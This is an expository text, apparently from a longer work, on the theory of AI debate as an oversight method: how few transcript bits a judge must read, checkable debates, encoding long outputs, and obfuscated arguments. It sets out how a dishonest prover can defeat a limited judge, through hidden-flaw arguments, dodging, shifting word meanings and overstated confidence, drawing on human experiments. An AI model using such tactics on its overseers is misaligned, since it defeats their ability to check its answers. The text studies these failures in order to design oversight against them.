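A judge who reads polynomially many bits can use an exponentially long transcript. In the debate about colouring a network of 2⁵⁰ points, the judge reads the formula that describes the network, Bob's 100-bit message and four bits of Alice's enormous table. To make full use of 2⁵⁰ rounds, a judge has to read more than 50 bits, because reading only 50 can't give access to enough positions.

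The colouring debate is useful only because the judge's computing time is limited too. With unlimited time, a judge could read the short formula and search for a colouring without the provers' help. Debate query complexity ignores computing time, so it is not very informative about such debates. It is most informative when the judge reads far fewer than *n* bits.

### The questions that need only logarithmic reading

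The main theorem by Brown-Cohen and colleagues is that the functions with debate query complexity O(log *n*), meaning at most some constant times log *n*, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly.

The suffix "/poly" means that the algorithm receives advice, a string of polynomial length that depends on the input's length but not its content. This advice is necessary in the theorem because debate query complexity is defined separately for each input length. The best judge for 1,001-bit inputs may be unrelated to the best judge for 1,000-bit inputs, and no single algorithm has to produce both.

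The proof that the judge needs to read only logarithmically many bits for any function in PSPACE/poly starts with an ordinary debate of polynomial length. In that debate, the judge reads the whole transcript and applies the rules, which a polynomial-size circuit can do. Alice adds a gate-by-gate record of this computation, Bob points to a gate that is wrong, and the judge checks only that gate.

For example, Alice writes 90,000 bits in the bisection debate about a machine with 300 bits of memory. If a circuit of 2²⁰ gates can check the whole exchange, the judge reads 23 bits to settle a dispute about a computation of up to 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps.

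Repeating the trick doesn't further reduce the number of bits the judge must read. A judge who has read 23 bits still has to turn them into a verdict, and a circuit that does this for every possible debate may need about 2²³ gates. Pointing to one of those gates takes 23 bits, and checking it takes three more, for a total of 26.

The other half of the theorem relies on removing the rounds that the judge doesn't read. If the judge reads only O(log *n*) bits, a debate of polynomial length is enough. A table of polynomial size can describe everything the judge does by listing, for each sequence of bits read so far, the next position to read or the final verdict. With this table as advice, a polynomial-time judge can run the debate, so the function belongs to PSPACE/poly.

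So if a polynomial-length debate with a polynomial-time judge can answer a question, it can do so with the judge reading only a logarithmic amount of the transcript. Any question in NEXP but outside PSPACE/poly requires the judge to read more than that.

### Why the judge can't read less

For a function that depends on every bit of its input, the judge must read more than log₂ *n* bits. Parity is such a function, because flipping any one bit changes the answer. Suppose the judge could never reach position 17. Two inputs that differ only there would produce the same game, so the same prover could force a win in both. But the right answers differ, so the judge would be wrong on one of them. All *n* positions must therefore be among the 2^ℓ − 1 that a judge reading ℓ bits can reach.

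For the parity of 2²⁰ bits, this means the judge must read at least 21 bits. A circuit of 1,048,575 XOR gates, which give 1 when their inputs differ, computes the answer, so step-pointing needs no more than 23. The minimum is therefore 21, 22 or 23 bits. The kind of gate makes little difference. Schnorr showed that parity of *n* bits takes 3(*n* − 1) gates without XOR gates, a result that *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026) uses as a standard example. Step-pointing on that larger circuit needs 25 bits.

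Letting the judge choose positions at random doesn't help much either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a judge who may err a third of the time still has to read at least log₂ *n* − 3 bits. They take pairs of inputs that differ in one bit and have different answers. For each pair they construct a single transcript that fits both inputs. The prover arguing for 0 plays as it would on the input whose answer is 0, and the prover arguing for 1 plays as it would on the other. The transcript is the same for both inputs, so the judge can tell them apart only by reading the bit where they differ.

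A judge who reads fewer than log₂ *n* − 3 bits on a fixed plan can reach less than an eighth of the input. In at least seven eighths of the input pairs, the judge gives both inputs the same verdict and is wrong on one, so the error rate is at least 7/16, about 44%. Choosing the plan at random can't bring the average error rate below that. For the parity of 2²⁰ bits, a randomised judge must read at least 17 bits, so randomness can reduce the 23 bits by at most six.

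Conversely, a judge without randomness can always replace a randomised one by reading moderately more bits. If the randomised judge reads *q* bits in a debate of *k* rounds, the deterministic judge needs to read only about *q* + log₂(2*k* + *n*) + 10. If the number of rounds is polynomial and *q* is logarithmic, this total is also logarithmic.

These lower bounds rely on the input being in its ordinary form, in which two inputs can differ in a single bit. Redundant encodings can reduce the number of bits the judge reads to a constant.

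### The link to circuit size

If a function has a small circuit, the judge can decide a debate about it by reading only a few bits of the transcript, so a function that requires the judge to read many bits can't have a small circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that if the judge must read at least log₂ *n* + 6 bits, every circuit for the function has at least 8*n* gates.

Lower bounds on circuit size, even ones as small as eight gates per input bit, are notoriously hard to prove for specific functions. *Convergent Gate Elimination* puts the records, as of February 2026, at about 5*n* for circuits of AND and OR gates and 3.1*n* for circuits that may use any two-input gate. A judge can check any two-input gate, so even a debate bound of log₂ *n* + 5, which implies 4*n* gates, would have beaten the 3.1*n* record.

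The usual method, gate elimination, fixes input bits one at a time and counts the gates that become unnecessary. According to *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (2026), one formal version of this method can't prove any bound above 5*n*. Debate offered another possible route because it turns a question about the number of gates into one about how much a judge must read.

The circuit records have since been broken. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published a paper on matrix multiplication, written by one of its models, that also contained a lower bound for element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether all the items in a list are different. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the computer scientists Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed that this lower bound led to the first circuit bound of this kind to grow faster than *n*.

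*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) then proved the version for ordinary circuits in the proof-checking language Lean. For lists of *n* bits in total, with items of a suitable length, the number of gates must grow at least as fast as *n*(log *n*)^η, where η is a positive number whose value the proof doesn't give. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (Zhou, 2026) extends the bound to versions of SAT, the problem of whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true.

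A debate lower bound of log₂ *n* + 6 would therefore no longer imply a circuit lower bound better than the best known. To do so, the debate bound would have to exceed log₂ *n* by roughly η log₂ log₂ *n*, which grows with *n*.

The new circuit bound rules out step-pointing on a circuit of linear size for element distinctness. It doesn't show that debates about element distinctness require the judge to read a lot, because some other protocol might need less reading. The effect on step-pointing is also small, since even if η were 1, a factor of log₂ *n* would add only four or five bits for a list of a million bits.

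### A million bits of input

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that for an input of a million bits, the judge needs only about 20, "regardless of the computational complexity of the problem being decided". Their own upper bound doesn't support this. Twenty is roughly log₂ of a million, which is the minimum for a function that depends on every input bit. The cost of step-pointing depends on the size of the circuit:

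| Gates in the circuit, for *n* = 1,000,000 | Bits the judge reads |
|---|---|
| *n* (a million) | 23 |
| 20*n* (20 million) | 28 |
| *n*² (10¹²) | 43 |
| *n*³ (10¹⁸) | 63 |

The figure of 20 is about right for circuits whose size is close to *n*, but it is only about half the correct figure for circuits of size *n*². The notation O(log *n*) doesn't show this difference because it ignores constant factors, such as the 2 in 2 log *n*. For a hard question in PSPACE, the relevant circuit is the one that checks the debate, and its size can also be a high power of *n*.

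A judge who reads exactly 20 bits can reach 1,048,575 positions. A million of those have to be in the input, which leaves only 48,575 for everything the provers write.

The growth is still slow. Going from a million gates to 10¹⁸ adds 40 bits, about the length of five letters in a standard computer encoding.

### What the count leaves out

The measure leaves out the provers' work. In the last row of the table, Alice has to write down 10¹⁸ gate values, which would take about 32 years at a billion a second. For a question in PSPACE, an honest prover may have to think through exponentially many possible debates before choosing a move. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) identify this as a limitation of the original debate framework and design protocols in which an honest prover needs only polynomially many steps. *Debate is efficient with your time* leaves open whether logarithmic reading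 is still enough when the provers have limited power.

Bob also has to be as capable as Alice, since he must find the one wrong gate. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) questions whether two AI models will be equally capable in practice, and develops single-prover protocols for some computations that consult human judgement. These include computations whose result stays the same even if a small fraction of the human answers are wrong.

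The main theorem also requires everyone to know exactly how the judge works. Alice can write out the judge's computation gate by gate only if there is an agreed circuit for it, and nobody has such a circuit for a human judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the judge is a language model whose inner workings the provers can't use. They also don't know whether debates between real language models would show the same logarithmic growth.

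Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the bits the judge reads, not the judgements a person makes, and leave the human-judgement oracle for future work. Li and colleagues instead count the questions that must be put to a person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that, under suitable assumptions, the 2023 protocols need only a constant number of such questions for any polynomial-time computation. But the judge also has to read each question, and in the version that *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses, the judge's work grows in proportion to the question's length.

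Suppose step 700,000 records a person's opinion on whether a contract clause is ambiguous, and the clause is 1,200 characters long, or 9,600 bits. The judge reads Bob's 20-bit pointer, Alice's one-bit answer and the clause, for a total of 9,621 bits instead of 23, and then asks a person one question. A lawyer might answer it in ten minutes. If the question were whether an entire merger agreement is fair to the smaller company, the answer would still be one bit, but the lawyer could need weeks to reach it.

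## How encoding changes what must be checked

In the million-step example, the judge can settle the dispute with 23 bits because Bob says where the error is. Otherwise, a judge checking steps at random would need to check 99% of them for a 99% chance of reaching step 700,000. The provers can make random checks far more effective by writing the transcript in a redundant form, so that a false claim causes errors in a large share of it.

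The answer itself must also be encoded, because the theory of debate deals with yes-or-no questions, while AI systems write programs and reports. A designer has to choose which yes-or-no claims will represent the output, and that choice determines which faults the judge can detect.

### Error-correcting codes

An error-correcting code turns each message into a longer string, called its encoding, so that the encodings of any two different messages differ in many positions. If two 1,000-bit outputs differ in a single bit, a judge who compares them at one random position has a 1 in 1,000 chance of noticing. If their encodings differ in at least 10% of positions, comparing the encodings instead raises that chance to at least 10%. The chance that 44 independent random checks all miss the difference is then at most 0.9⁴⁴, or just under 1%.

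Repetition doesn't achieve this. If a prover writes each bit ten times, the two outputs become 10,000 bits long but differ in only ten of them, which is still 1 in 1,000. In a good code, each message bit must affect many positions.

*Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) uses a code that lists the parity of every subset of the message bits. A three-bit message has eight subsets, so 101 becomes 01011010 and 100 becomes 00001111. These encodings differ in four of the eight positions, and the encodings of any two different messages differ in exactly half their positions. Checking seven random positions therefore tells two messages apart more than 99% of the time.

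The parity code produces very long encodings because it has one bit for every subset of the message's bits, and a 1,000-bit message has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets. Condon and colleagues therefore first represent the message by the values of a polynomial at many points, then apply the parity code to each of these short values, which keeps the length of the whole encoding polynomial in the length of the message. Other codes lengthen a message only by a constant factor.

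A code can also repair damage. If any two valid encodings differ in more than 20% of their positions, a string with up to 10% of its positions changed is still closest to the original encoding, and a decoder can recover the message. But a prover can write a string that isn't close to any valid encoding. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, a transcript can be any string, and only the judge's rules give it a meaning. A debate that relies on a code therefore needs a rule that makes a prover lose for writing a bad encoding.

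### Debates that a judge can sample

Condon and colleagues imagine a voter who has time to hear only a few random sound bites of a debate between two candidates. They show that, with the right debate format, the voter can still work out who won.

In a probabilistically checkable debate, the provers finish the transcript before the judge tosses any coins. The judge then reads a few positions, chosen using the coin tosses and possibly the input. The choice can't depend on anything in the transcript, so Bob can't use it to tell the judge where to look. If Alice's claim is true, she can make the judge accept regardless of the coin tosses. If it is false, Bob can keep the chance of acceptance to at most one half. Checking the same transcript ten times, with new coin tosses for each check, reduces that chance to at most 1 in 1,024.

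Their main theorem is that a judge who tosses O(log *n*) coins and reads a constant number of transcript bits can answer exactly the questions in PSPACE. The coins partly replace Bob's pointer, since 20 tosses can select one of 2²⁰ positions. Without coins, a judge who reads a constant number of bits at positions fixed in advance can answer only the questions in P.

The theorem extends the PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, an earlier result about single provers. Under the PCP theorem, a prover can write the evidence for any "yes" answer to an NP question in a form that a judge can check by reading a constant number of bits.

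Condon and colleagues first design a debate in which the judge reads only four whole turns. If the original debate has 100 turns, the provers could cheat in the 96 that the judge doesn't read. In the new format, each prover therefore uses every turn to restate the argument so far and reply to all the opponent's legitimate challenges. The new debate also runs for many more than 100 turns.

At the end, the judge reads the last two turns. If they agree on a complete line of 100 moves, the judge checks who won it. If the line is incomplete, one prover has stalled or changed its story, so the judge picks an earlier pair of turns at random and compares it with the final two. If Alice stalled, she can pass this comparison only at pairs where the agreed line grew longer, which can happen at most 99 times. A debate of 4,003 turns has 2,000 earlier pairs to pick from, so she passes with probability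 at most 99/2,000, about 5%.

The remaining step is to have the judge read single bits instead of whole turns. The provers encode every turn, and Alice ends with a long message containing a checkable proof for each possible outcome of the judge's coin flips. Each proof is meant to show that the judge would have accepted after reading the corresponding turns in full. The judge samples a few bits from one proof and from the encoded turns it refers to.

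Bob could try to sabotage this by writing turns that aren't valid encodings. If he does, Alice may prove it, and the judge then accepts. She also has to re-encode Bob's turns in her final message and prove, bit by bit, that she copied them correctly. If she changes the meaning of a validly encoded turn, her copy differs from the original in a fixed fraction of its bits, so a random comparison has a fixed chance of exposing her.

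All the judge's errors favour Alice, because a true claim always passes. Condon and colleagues remove this bias by running two debates, one for the claim and one for its opposite. The judge names a winner only if one side fails a check, and otherwise answers "I don't know". This judge never names the wrong winner, and the chance of "I don't know" is at most one half.

### Drucker's shorter transcripts

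The 1995 format produces very long transcripts because the provers keep restating the argument. Drucker estimates in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* (2011) that this makes their length grow at least as fast as the cube of the original problem's size, even with better proof systems than were available in 1995. His own construction avoids the restatements.

The construction first converts an ordinary debate into a stable one. In a stable debate, if the claim is false, an honest Bob can ensure that the transcript differs in at least a fixed fraction of its bits from every transcript the judge would accept. In an ordinary debate, changing a single bit may turn a losing transcript for Alice into a winning one, and a random sample of the bits would almost certainly miss the change.

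An ordinary code works on a complete message, but the provers in a debate write their messages in response to each other. If each turn is one bit and the provers encode each turn separately, changing a bit changes only the encoding of that turn, which is a tiny part of a long transcript.

Drucker borrows a solution from research on conversations over noisy lines. Leonard Schulman showed that two people can encode any conversation so that it survives even if an adversary changes 1 in 240 bits, and that the encoding lengthens the conversation only by a constant factor. Drucker uses a later method by Mark Braverman and Anup Rao, which tolerates changes to nearly a quarter of the symbols if the alphabet is large enough.

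Both methods rely on tree codes, in which each new symbol depends on everything the sender has encoded so far. Once two histories diverge, most of their encoded symbols differ from that point on. For example, if two histories of 100 symbols first differ at the 41st, the tree code in Drucker's construction gives them encodings that differ in at least 53 of the last 60 positions. A small alteration to the transcript therefore can't make one line of argument look like another.

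The provers might not follow the encoding rules, so Drucker adds a short debate about whether Alice did. Alice states what the dialogue decoded to and writes a protected copy of the whole exchange. Bob can then challenge how she applied the rules, for instance by naming a symbol she miscalculated. Alice loses if her copy differs noticeably from the original.

This debate has a constant number of turns, however long the dialogue was. Each turn can therefore take up a fixed share of the transcript, and an ordinary error-correcting code can protect it. Bob's encoding doesn't need a separate check, because Alice wins if he sends symbols so garbled that the dialogue never reaches a complete line of argument.

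The construction relies heavily on the provers' unlimited power. When Drucker wrote, nobody knew how to explicitly build tree codes good enough for these methods, or how to decode them quickly after deliberate damage. Alice therefore proposes a tree code, and Bob may look for two histories that it fails to keep apart. The provers also debate what a damaged message decodes to, so the judge doesn't have to decode it.

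Alice finishes by writing a string that is meant to prove that the judge of the stable debate would accept the transcript. The string uses a variant of probabilistically checkable proofs that Irit Dinur made much shorter. If the judge would accept the transcript, Alice can write a string that passes every check. If the transcript is far from every acceptable one, a fixed fraction of the checks fail whatever she writes. Stability ensures that the transcript is this far from acceptable when the claim is false and Bob plays well.

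In spot-checking, the judge picks one check at random and reads two symbols from an alphabet of fixed size. A false claim fails the check with some fixed probability. If that probability were 1%, for example, 459 checks would catch a false claim 99% of the time, whether the original judge was a circuit of a thousand gates or a billion.

The transcript's length is nearly linear in *s*, the size of the circuit that judges the original debate. Drucker writes this as Õ(*s*), meaning at most *s* multiplied by some power of log *s*. If that power were 2, a circuit of 2²⁰ gates would give a transcript of about 2²⁰ × 20², or 420 million, bits, ignoring constant factors. Cubic growth would give about 10¹⁸ bits. For a computation with *S* bits of memory, the length is Õ(*S*²), so sampling multiplies the roughly *S*² bits that bisection needs by only logarithmic factors.

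The transcript's length depends on the judge's circuit rather than on how much the provers originally wrote. A short debate with a complicated judge still becomes a long transcript, and Drucker thinks it unlikely that a general method can avoid this. The number of turns can also rise sharply, because his method first breaks the debate into single-bit turns. This suits provers who already alternate bit by bit, but it would split ten long speeches into a very large number of turns.

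### Why constant reading is possible

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a log *n* lower bound on the number of bits the judge reads, even if the judge tosses coins. This is consistent with probabilistically checkable debates, where the judge reads only a constant number of transcript bits, because the lower bound also counts input bits. Drucker's judge can read the whole input without it being counted, and uses it to work out which checks are possible.

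If the question is the parity of the input, for example, this judge can calculate it without reading any of the transcript.

Encoding the input would avoid the log *n* bound, because the bound relies on inputs that differ in only one bit, and no two valid encodings are that close. The proof systems used by Condon and colleagues can check a statement about encoded inputs by reading a constant number of bits. However, someone the judge trusts must first read and encode the whole input. This could be worthwhile for a large archive used in many debates, but not for a document used in only one.

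*Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (Gezer, 2026) describes a judge that needs only a constant number of coin tosses and a constant amount of memory for any question in P. The judge reads the transcript from beginning to end but stores very little of it.

The provers simulate a simple machine with several reading heads that move over the input. At each step, Alice reports what every head sees. The judge secretly picks one head and follows it, so Alice risks being caught whenever she lies. With four heads, the judge picks one with two coin tosses and catches a lie at least a quarter of the time. Seventeen runs use 34 coin tosses and reduce the chance of missing a false claim to below 1%, however long the input is. Gezer also lets Bob concede a run after a lie that the judge missed. Otherwise Alice could use the lie to keep the run going forever,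 and the judge would never reach the next one.

### Faithfully encoded falsehoods

An error-correcting code can expose tampering, but not a false record that a prover has encoded correctly. If Alice writes 1 instead of 0 at step 700,000 and encodes her record correctly, the encoding is still valid. In Drucker's construction, the final proof string exposes the error because it connects the transcript to a circuit that everyone knows.

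Sampling bits of the encoding no longer catches a false step when that step records human judgement. Suppose step 700,000 says that people would find a contract clause unambiguous, when they would find it ambiguous. Dinur's method needs a circuit, and nobody has one for what people would say. Alice can treat the false claim as a fact and encode it consistently, and every bit the judge samples will agree with it.

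Step-pointing still works here if Bob can find the error, because he can tell the judge which question to ask a person.

### From yes-or-no questions to longer answers

Li and colleagues follow the usual practice of representing a problem as the set of inputs for which the correct answer is "yes". This covers "does this program contain a bug?" but not "write me a program". To apply the theory to a longer output, a designer has to turn it into claims that are true or false. Suppose someone asks Alice to sort a list or to write a program that sorts lists:

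| Form of the output | Example of a claim | What the judge checks |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | This program is acceptable for this request | The test or property that the provers dispute |
| Separate bits | Bit 17 of the sorted list is 1 | One debate about each bit in question |
| Formal proof | These lines prove that the program always returns a list in order | The lines, usually by computer, and whether the formal statement matches the request |
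| Stated probability | This program is correct with probability 95% | Whether such estimates match the results over many cases |

The judge may also not have time to read long outputs. Irving and colleagues give the example of a 100-page summary of the effects of quantitative easing, a policy in which central banks buy bonds. They propose that both provers fix their full answers at the start, then reveal only the parts they want to argue about. Fixing the answers first stops a prover from rewriting page 60 after hearing an objection to it. If one prover's answer would be dangerous to read, the other can warn the judge while most of it stays hidden. The method works only if a prover can't misquote the hidden text.

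### Checking an output as a relation

A relation specifies which outputs are acceptable for which requests. Whether *y* is acceptable for *x* is a yes-or-no question about the pair, so the existing protocols apply directly. If Alice's sorting program is faulty, Bob names a list on which it fails, and the judge runs the program on that list.

The judge can't detect faults the relation doesn't cover. If "acceptable" means only that the program returns the right list, a program that takes an hour or sends a copy of the list to a stranger also passes. Adding speed and privacy requirements to the relation would rule out such programs, but the designer has to think of those requirements in advance.

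Checking an output against a relation also doesn't establish whether a better output exists. To claim that her program is the fastest possible, Alice would have to defend it against every alternative, and Bob would have to be allowed to propose alternatives. The vacation debate works this way, since Bob can defeat "Alaska" by naming a better destination.

When many outputs are acceptable, a correct verdict doesn't determine which of them the prover chose, a gap that *Unexploitable search* examines.

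### Checking an output bit by bit

If a request has exactly one right answer, such as sorting a list of numbers, the provers can debate each bit of the answer separately. A 1,000-bit answer gives 1,000 yes-or-no questions of the form "is bit *i* equal to 1?"

If each bit's debate independently gives the wrong result 1% of the time, the chance that all 1,000 bits are right is about 1 in 23,000. For the whole answer to be right 99% of the time, the error rate per bit has to fall to about 1 in 100,000, so the judge would have to repeat each debate and take the majority verdict.

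The provers have less to debate if Alice states the full answer first. Bob can then use ten bits to name a wrong one, and the provers debate only that bit. If Bob can't tell which bit is wrong, the judge can pick random positions in an error-correcting encoding, and the provers debate what the right answer's encoding contains there. With the code from the earlier example, a wrong answer's encoding differs from the right one's in at least 10% of positions. If each debate gives the right result, 44 of them expose the error with 99% probability.

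Debating bits separately fails when there are several right answers. Suppose two neighbouring points must be different colours, one red and one blue. "The first point can be red" and "the second point can be red" are both true, but the points can't both be red. The designer could make the answer unique by requiring the first valid colouring in alphabetical order. But then Alice has to show that no earlier colouring is valid, which is usually harder than showing that hers is.

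Bits are also hard for people to judge. A person can say whether a summary is misleading, but not whether a given bit in the encoding of the best summary should be 1. For text, claims about a sentence or paragraph are easier to judge but less precise.

### Formal proofs

If Alice writes her argument as a formal proof, in a language such as Lean, a computer can check that every line follows from earlier lines and the accepted axioms. The judge then doesn't need to trust Alice or hear from Bob. If the proof is too long for the judge's computer to check, Bob can name a faulty line, just as he names a faulty step in the million-step example.

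A checked proof establishes the formal statement, which may not be what the person wanted. For example, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the statement "the program always returns a list in order", because an empty list has nothing out of order. To rule this program out, the statement must also require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. A judge using formal proofs should therefore spend most of their time on the statement and its definitions, which are often much shorter than the proof.

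Many claims have no formal proof because they depend on human judgement. In their work on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count any text as a proof if an algorithm can check it within a set time while consulting the human-judgement oracle. Their results concern questions whose correct answer has such a proof, whether that answer is "yes" or "no".

Writing these proofs out in full can be a lot of work. In the example of one AI reviewing another's code, the 2023 protocols would require the programmer to document how and why every piece of the code works, and to answer every plausible objection before the reviewer raised it. In the original back-and-forth, the programmer had to explain only one function and one library call.

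### Stated probabilities

A prover who isn't sure of the answer can give a probability instead. A single result can't show that the probability was wrong. A forecast of a 90% chance of rain may have been reasonable even if the day was dry. The judge has to compare many forecasts with what happened, or use a reward that is highest on average when the prover's estimates are accurate.

Probability estimates can be accurate on average and still be of little use. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning will be right on average but won't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Similarly, a prover could give every program in a large set the same chance of containing a bug. The average would be accurate, but the judge couldn't use the estimates to decide which programs to reject.

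Separate probabilities also leave out how claims depend on each other. Suppose an argument needs ten sub-claims to be true, and Bob gives each a 90% chance. If the errors are independent, all ten are true with probability 0.9¹⁰, about 35%. But if Bob knows that exactly one sub-claim is false and can't tell which, he would still give each a 90% chance, even though they can't all be true.

The prover-estimator protocol therefore requires Bob to give a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of true and false sub-claims. For ten sub-claims, he gives 1,024 probabilities instead of ten. He can then report that the argument certainly contains an error without having to say where it is.

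## When the honest prover cannot find the error

In the million-step example, Bob finds Alice's mistake by rerunning her computation and comparing the results with her record. That takes about a million steps, which is easy for a computer. But Alice can also make arguments that are too large for Bob to check, and he may be able to prove that such an argument is wrong without being able to find the error. An obfuscated argument contains an error that neither prover can feasibly locate, though both may know it is there. The theory of all-powerful provers doesn't cover this problem.

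### A false claim about prime factors

Suppose someone multiplies two primes of 1,024 bits each and publishes only the product, *N*, which has about 617 digits. Alice claims that *N* is prime. Any composite number has a factor between 2 and its square root, so she divides that range into *q* intervals. For each interval she claims that it contains no factor of *N*, and exactly one of these *q* claims is false.

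Bob can quickly show that Alice is wrong. If an odd number *N* is prime, then 2 to the power *N* − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *N*. For 91, the remainder is 64, which proves that 91 isn't prime without revealing its factors, 7 and 13. For a 2,048-bit number, the calculation takes about 2,000 squarings, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second.

However, Bob can't tell which interval contains the factor. Suppose *q* is 2²⁰. If he could reliably pick the right interval, he could cut it into 2²⁰ parts, pick again, and repeat until he had the factor itself after about 52 picks. Locating the false claim is therefore about as hard as factoring *N*, and nobody knows how to factor numbers this large on an ordinary computer.

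If Bob picks an interval at random, he has about a one-in-a-million chance of picking the one that contains the factor. Otherwise he disputes a true claim and loses. Alice therefore usually wins, even though she doesn't know where the factor is either.

Letting Bob win by saying "there is an error somewhere" would not help, because a dishonest prover could say the same about any long, correct argument. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* explains that a correct argument and an obfuscated one look almost identical to the judge, because almost every step of the obfuscated argument is right.

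They don't expect this example to fool anyone. Bob can support his primality test with a fairly short proof that it works, and explain that an error in that proof would be much easier to find than a factor of *N*. They worry more about arguments on ordinary subjects, where the judge has no such clue.

### How to build an obfuscated argument

Alice can build an obfuscated argument without any special mathematics. Suppose she wants to defend the false statement "9 is prime". She picks a statement that neither prover can check, such as "the 10⁴⁰th decimal digit of π is even", and makes two claims:

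- The digit is even.
- If the digit is even, then 9 is prime.

Exactly one of these claims is false. If the digit is even, the second claim is false. If the digit is odd, the first is false, and the second counts as true in logic because its condition isn't met. Bob can do no better than give each claim a 50% chance of being false.

Barnes and Christiano show that Alice can keep splitting claims into slightly more elaborate pairs so that exactly one claim remains false. After 20 levels she has 1,048,576 claims, each equally likely to be the false one. A judge who checked 10,000 of them at random would have less than a 1% chance of finding it.

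Nobody would accept a link between π and whether 9 is prime, so in a real debate Alice would choose statements that sound relevant, would support her answer if true, and have about a 50% chance of being true even if her answer is wrong. After many rounds, either the claim she is defending happens to be true, or she has collected enough unchallenged falsehoods to support her answer.

### Experiments with human debaters

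Barnes, Christiano and their colleagues found this problem at OpenAI in 2019 and 2020, in experiments with people standing in for AI systems. Debaters who understood physics each argued for either the right answer to a puzzle or a wrong one, before judges who knew little physics.

Barnes and colleagues describe a first version in which the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. The team planned to show the transcripts to online workers and compare their accuracy with that of people who saw no arguments, or only a single explanation that might be right or wrong. They dropped this plan, partly because the workers tended to rush.

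The team then divided debates into rounds. Each debater supported a position with two to four short claims and could object to the other's claims. One disputed objection became the subject of the next round, and whoever won the last round won the debate. At first, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue, to test the rules in the worst case.

Each time dishonest debaters found a way to win or stall, the team changed the rules:

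| What the dishonest debater did | What the team added |
|---|---|
| Dodged questions and steered away from weak points | Rounds that each deal with one disputed claim |
| Made true statements that were misleading together | The option to dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Changed the meaning of a word during the debate | Cross-examination |
| Kept returning to the same question | A small charge, taken from the debater's score, for choosing the next topic |
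| Overstated how certain a claim was | Scores based on the stated probabilities |

The penalty works because an honest debater can recover it by leading the debate to a real error, while a dishonest debater has no error to find and keeps accumulating penalties.

The scoring rule discourages small exaggerations. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge picks the debater whose figure turned out closer, the exaggeration wins 98 times out of 100. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, the dishonest debater scores about 0.02 points more than the honest figure would when the claim is true but about 5.3 points less when it is false, and so does worse on average.

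The judges also needed screening, so the team accepted only online workers who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong. These workers read carefully but still found the debate questions hard.

None of these changes stopped obfuscated arguments. Barnes and Christiano say that a dishonest debater could apparently construct one for every physics question they had been studying. Examining every claim seemed to be the only way to find the flaw.

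Honest arguments could be large too. In two examples, the honest debater had already made around 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. On the claims they had fully broken down, the debaters disagreed by at most about four percentage points (near 100% versus 96%). To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano consider unreasonable to expect.

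In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes said the team had not robustly shown by experiment that the strategy works. They had written a number of obfuscated arguments, looked them over and found them convincing, but had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. The work shows that people can write plausible obfuscated arguments, but not how often such arguments would win.

### What limited provers can still settle

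Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust a large argument only if random checks would find its flaws. The argument must therefore be short enough to check, or its conclusion must stay true unless many of its steps are wrong.

The loss is large in terms of complexity classes. Debate with cross-examination can settle every question in NEXP if the provers have unlimited computing power, but Barnes and Christiano say that the judge can trust only conclusions in MA if the provers are limited to polynomial time. MA is like NP, except that the algorithm checking the evidence may use randomness and occasionally make errors.

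Experts know many things that they can't support with evidence of this kind. A physicist may have good reason to be 90% sure of an answer, based on years of solving similar problems, but be unable to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

AI models have a similar difficulty. Barnes gave Filan the example of a model that relies on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. In principle, the model could state how well the rule did on each half of the training data, and an opponent could dispute one half, then a quarter within it, and so on, as in bisection. But a trained model doesn't keep a record of its results on each example, so neither prover could do this well.

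One reader of *Debate update* suggested making both provers write out their full arguments before the debate, so that each could quote any unsupported line in the other's. This works if the arguments are short enough to write down. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras later built a formal theory for this case.

### Doubly-efficient debate

A debate is doubly efficient if both the judge and the honest prover can work quickly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) require the honest prover to win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited time. The judge may ask the human-judgement oracle only a few questions, ideally a number that doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

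Their simplest protocol applies step-pointing to arguments that include human judgements. It assumes that everyone would give the same answer to a given question. The provers and the judge start from an agreed set of instructions, which may be in ordinary language. Where a step calls for a person's opinion, Alice predicts it, and if Bob disputes that step, the judge asks a person one question.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice's instructions are to find the relevant studies, discard any with clearly flawed methods, and analyse the rest. Suppose this takes 100,000 judgements, and Alice writes down each one with her reasons. If Bob objects that she was wrong to discard a study, a person reads the relevant passage and decides whether the flaw is real.

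Even with unlimited computing power, a dishonest Alice can't write an error-free record that ends in a wrong answer. The instructions determine each entry from the ones before it, so only one record has no wrong steps, and that record ends in the right answer. An honest Bob follows the instructions himself and names the first entry where her record differs from his.

For an argument of *T* steps, each honest prover does work proportional to *T* log *T*. The log *T* factor comes from keeping track of positions in the record.

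Alice can't use the interval argument about *N* under these rules. If the instructions are to run a primality test, she has to write down the steps of that test. If they are to try every possible divisor up to the square root of *N*, the record would need about 2¹⁰²⁴ entries, too many for either prover to write.

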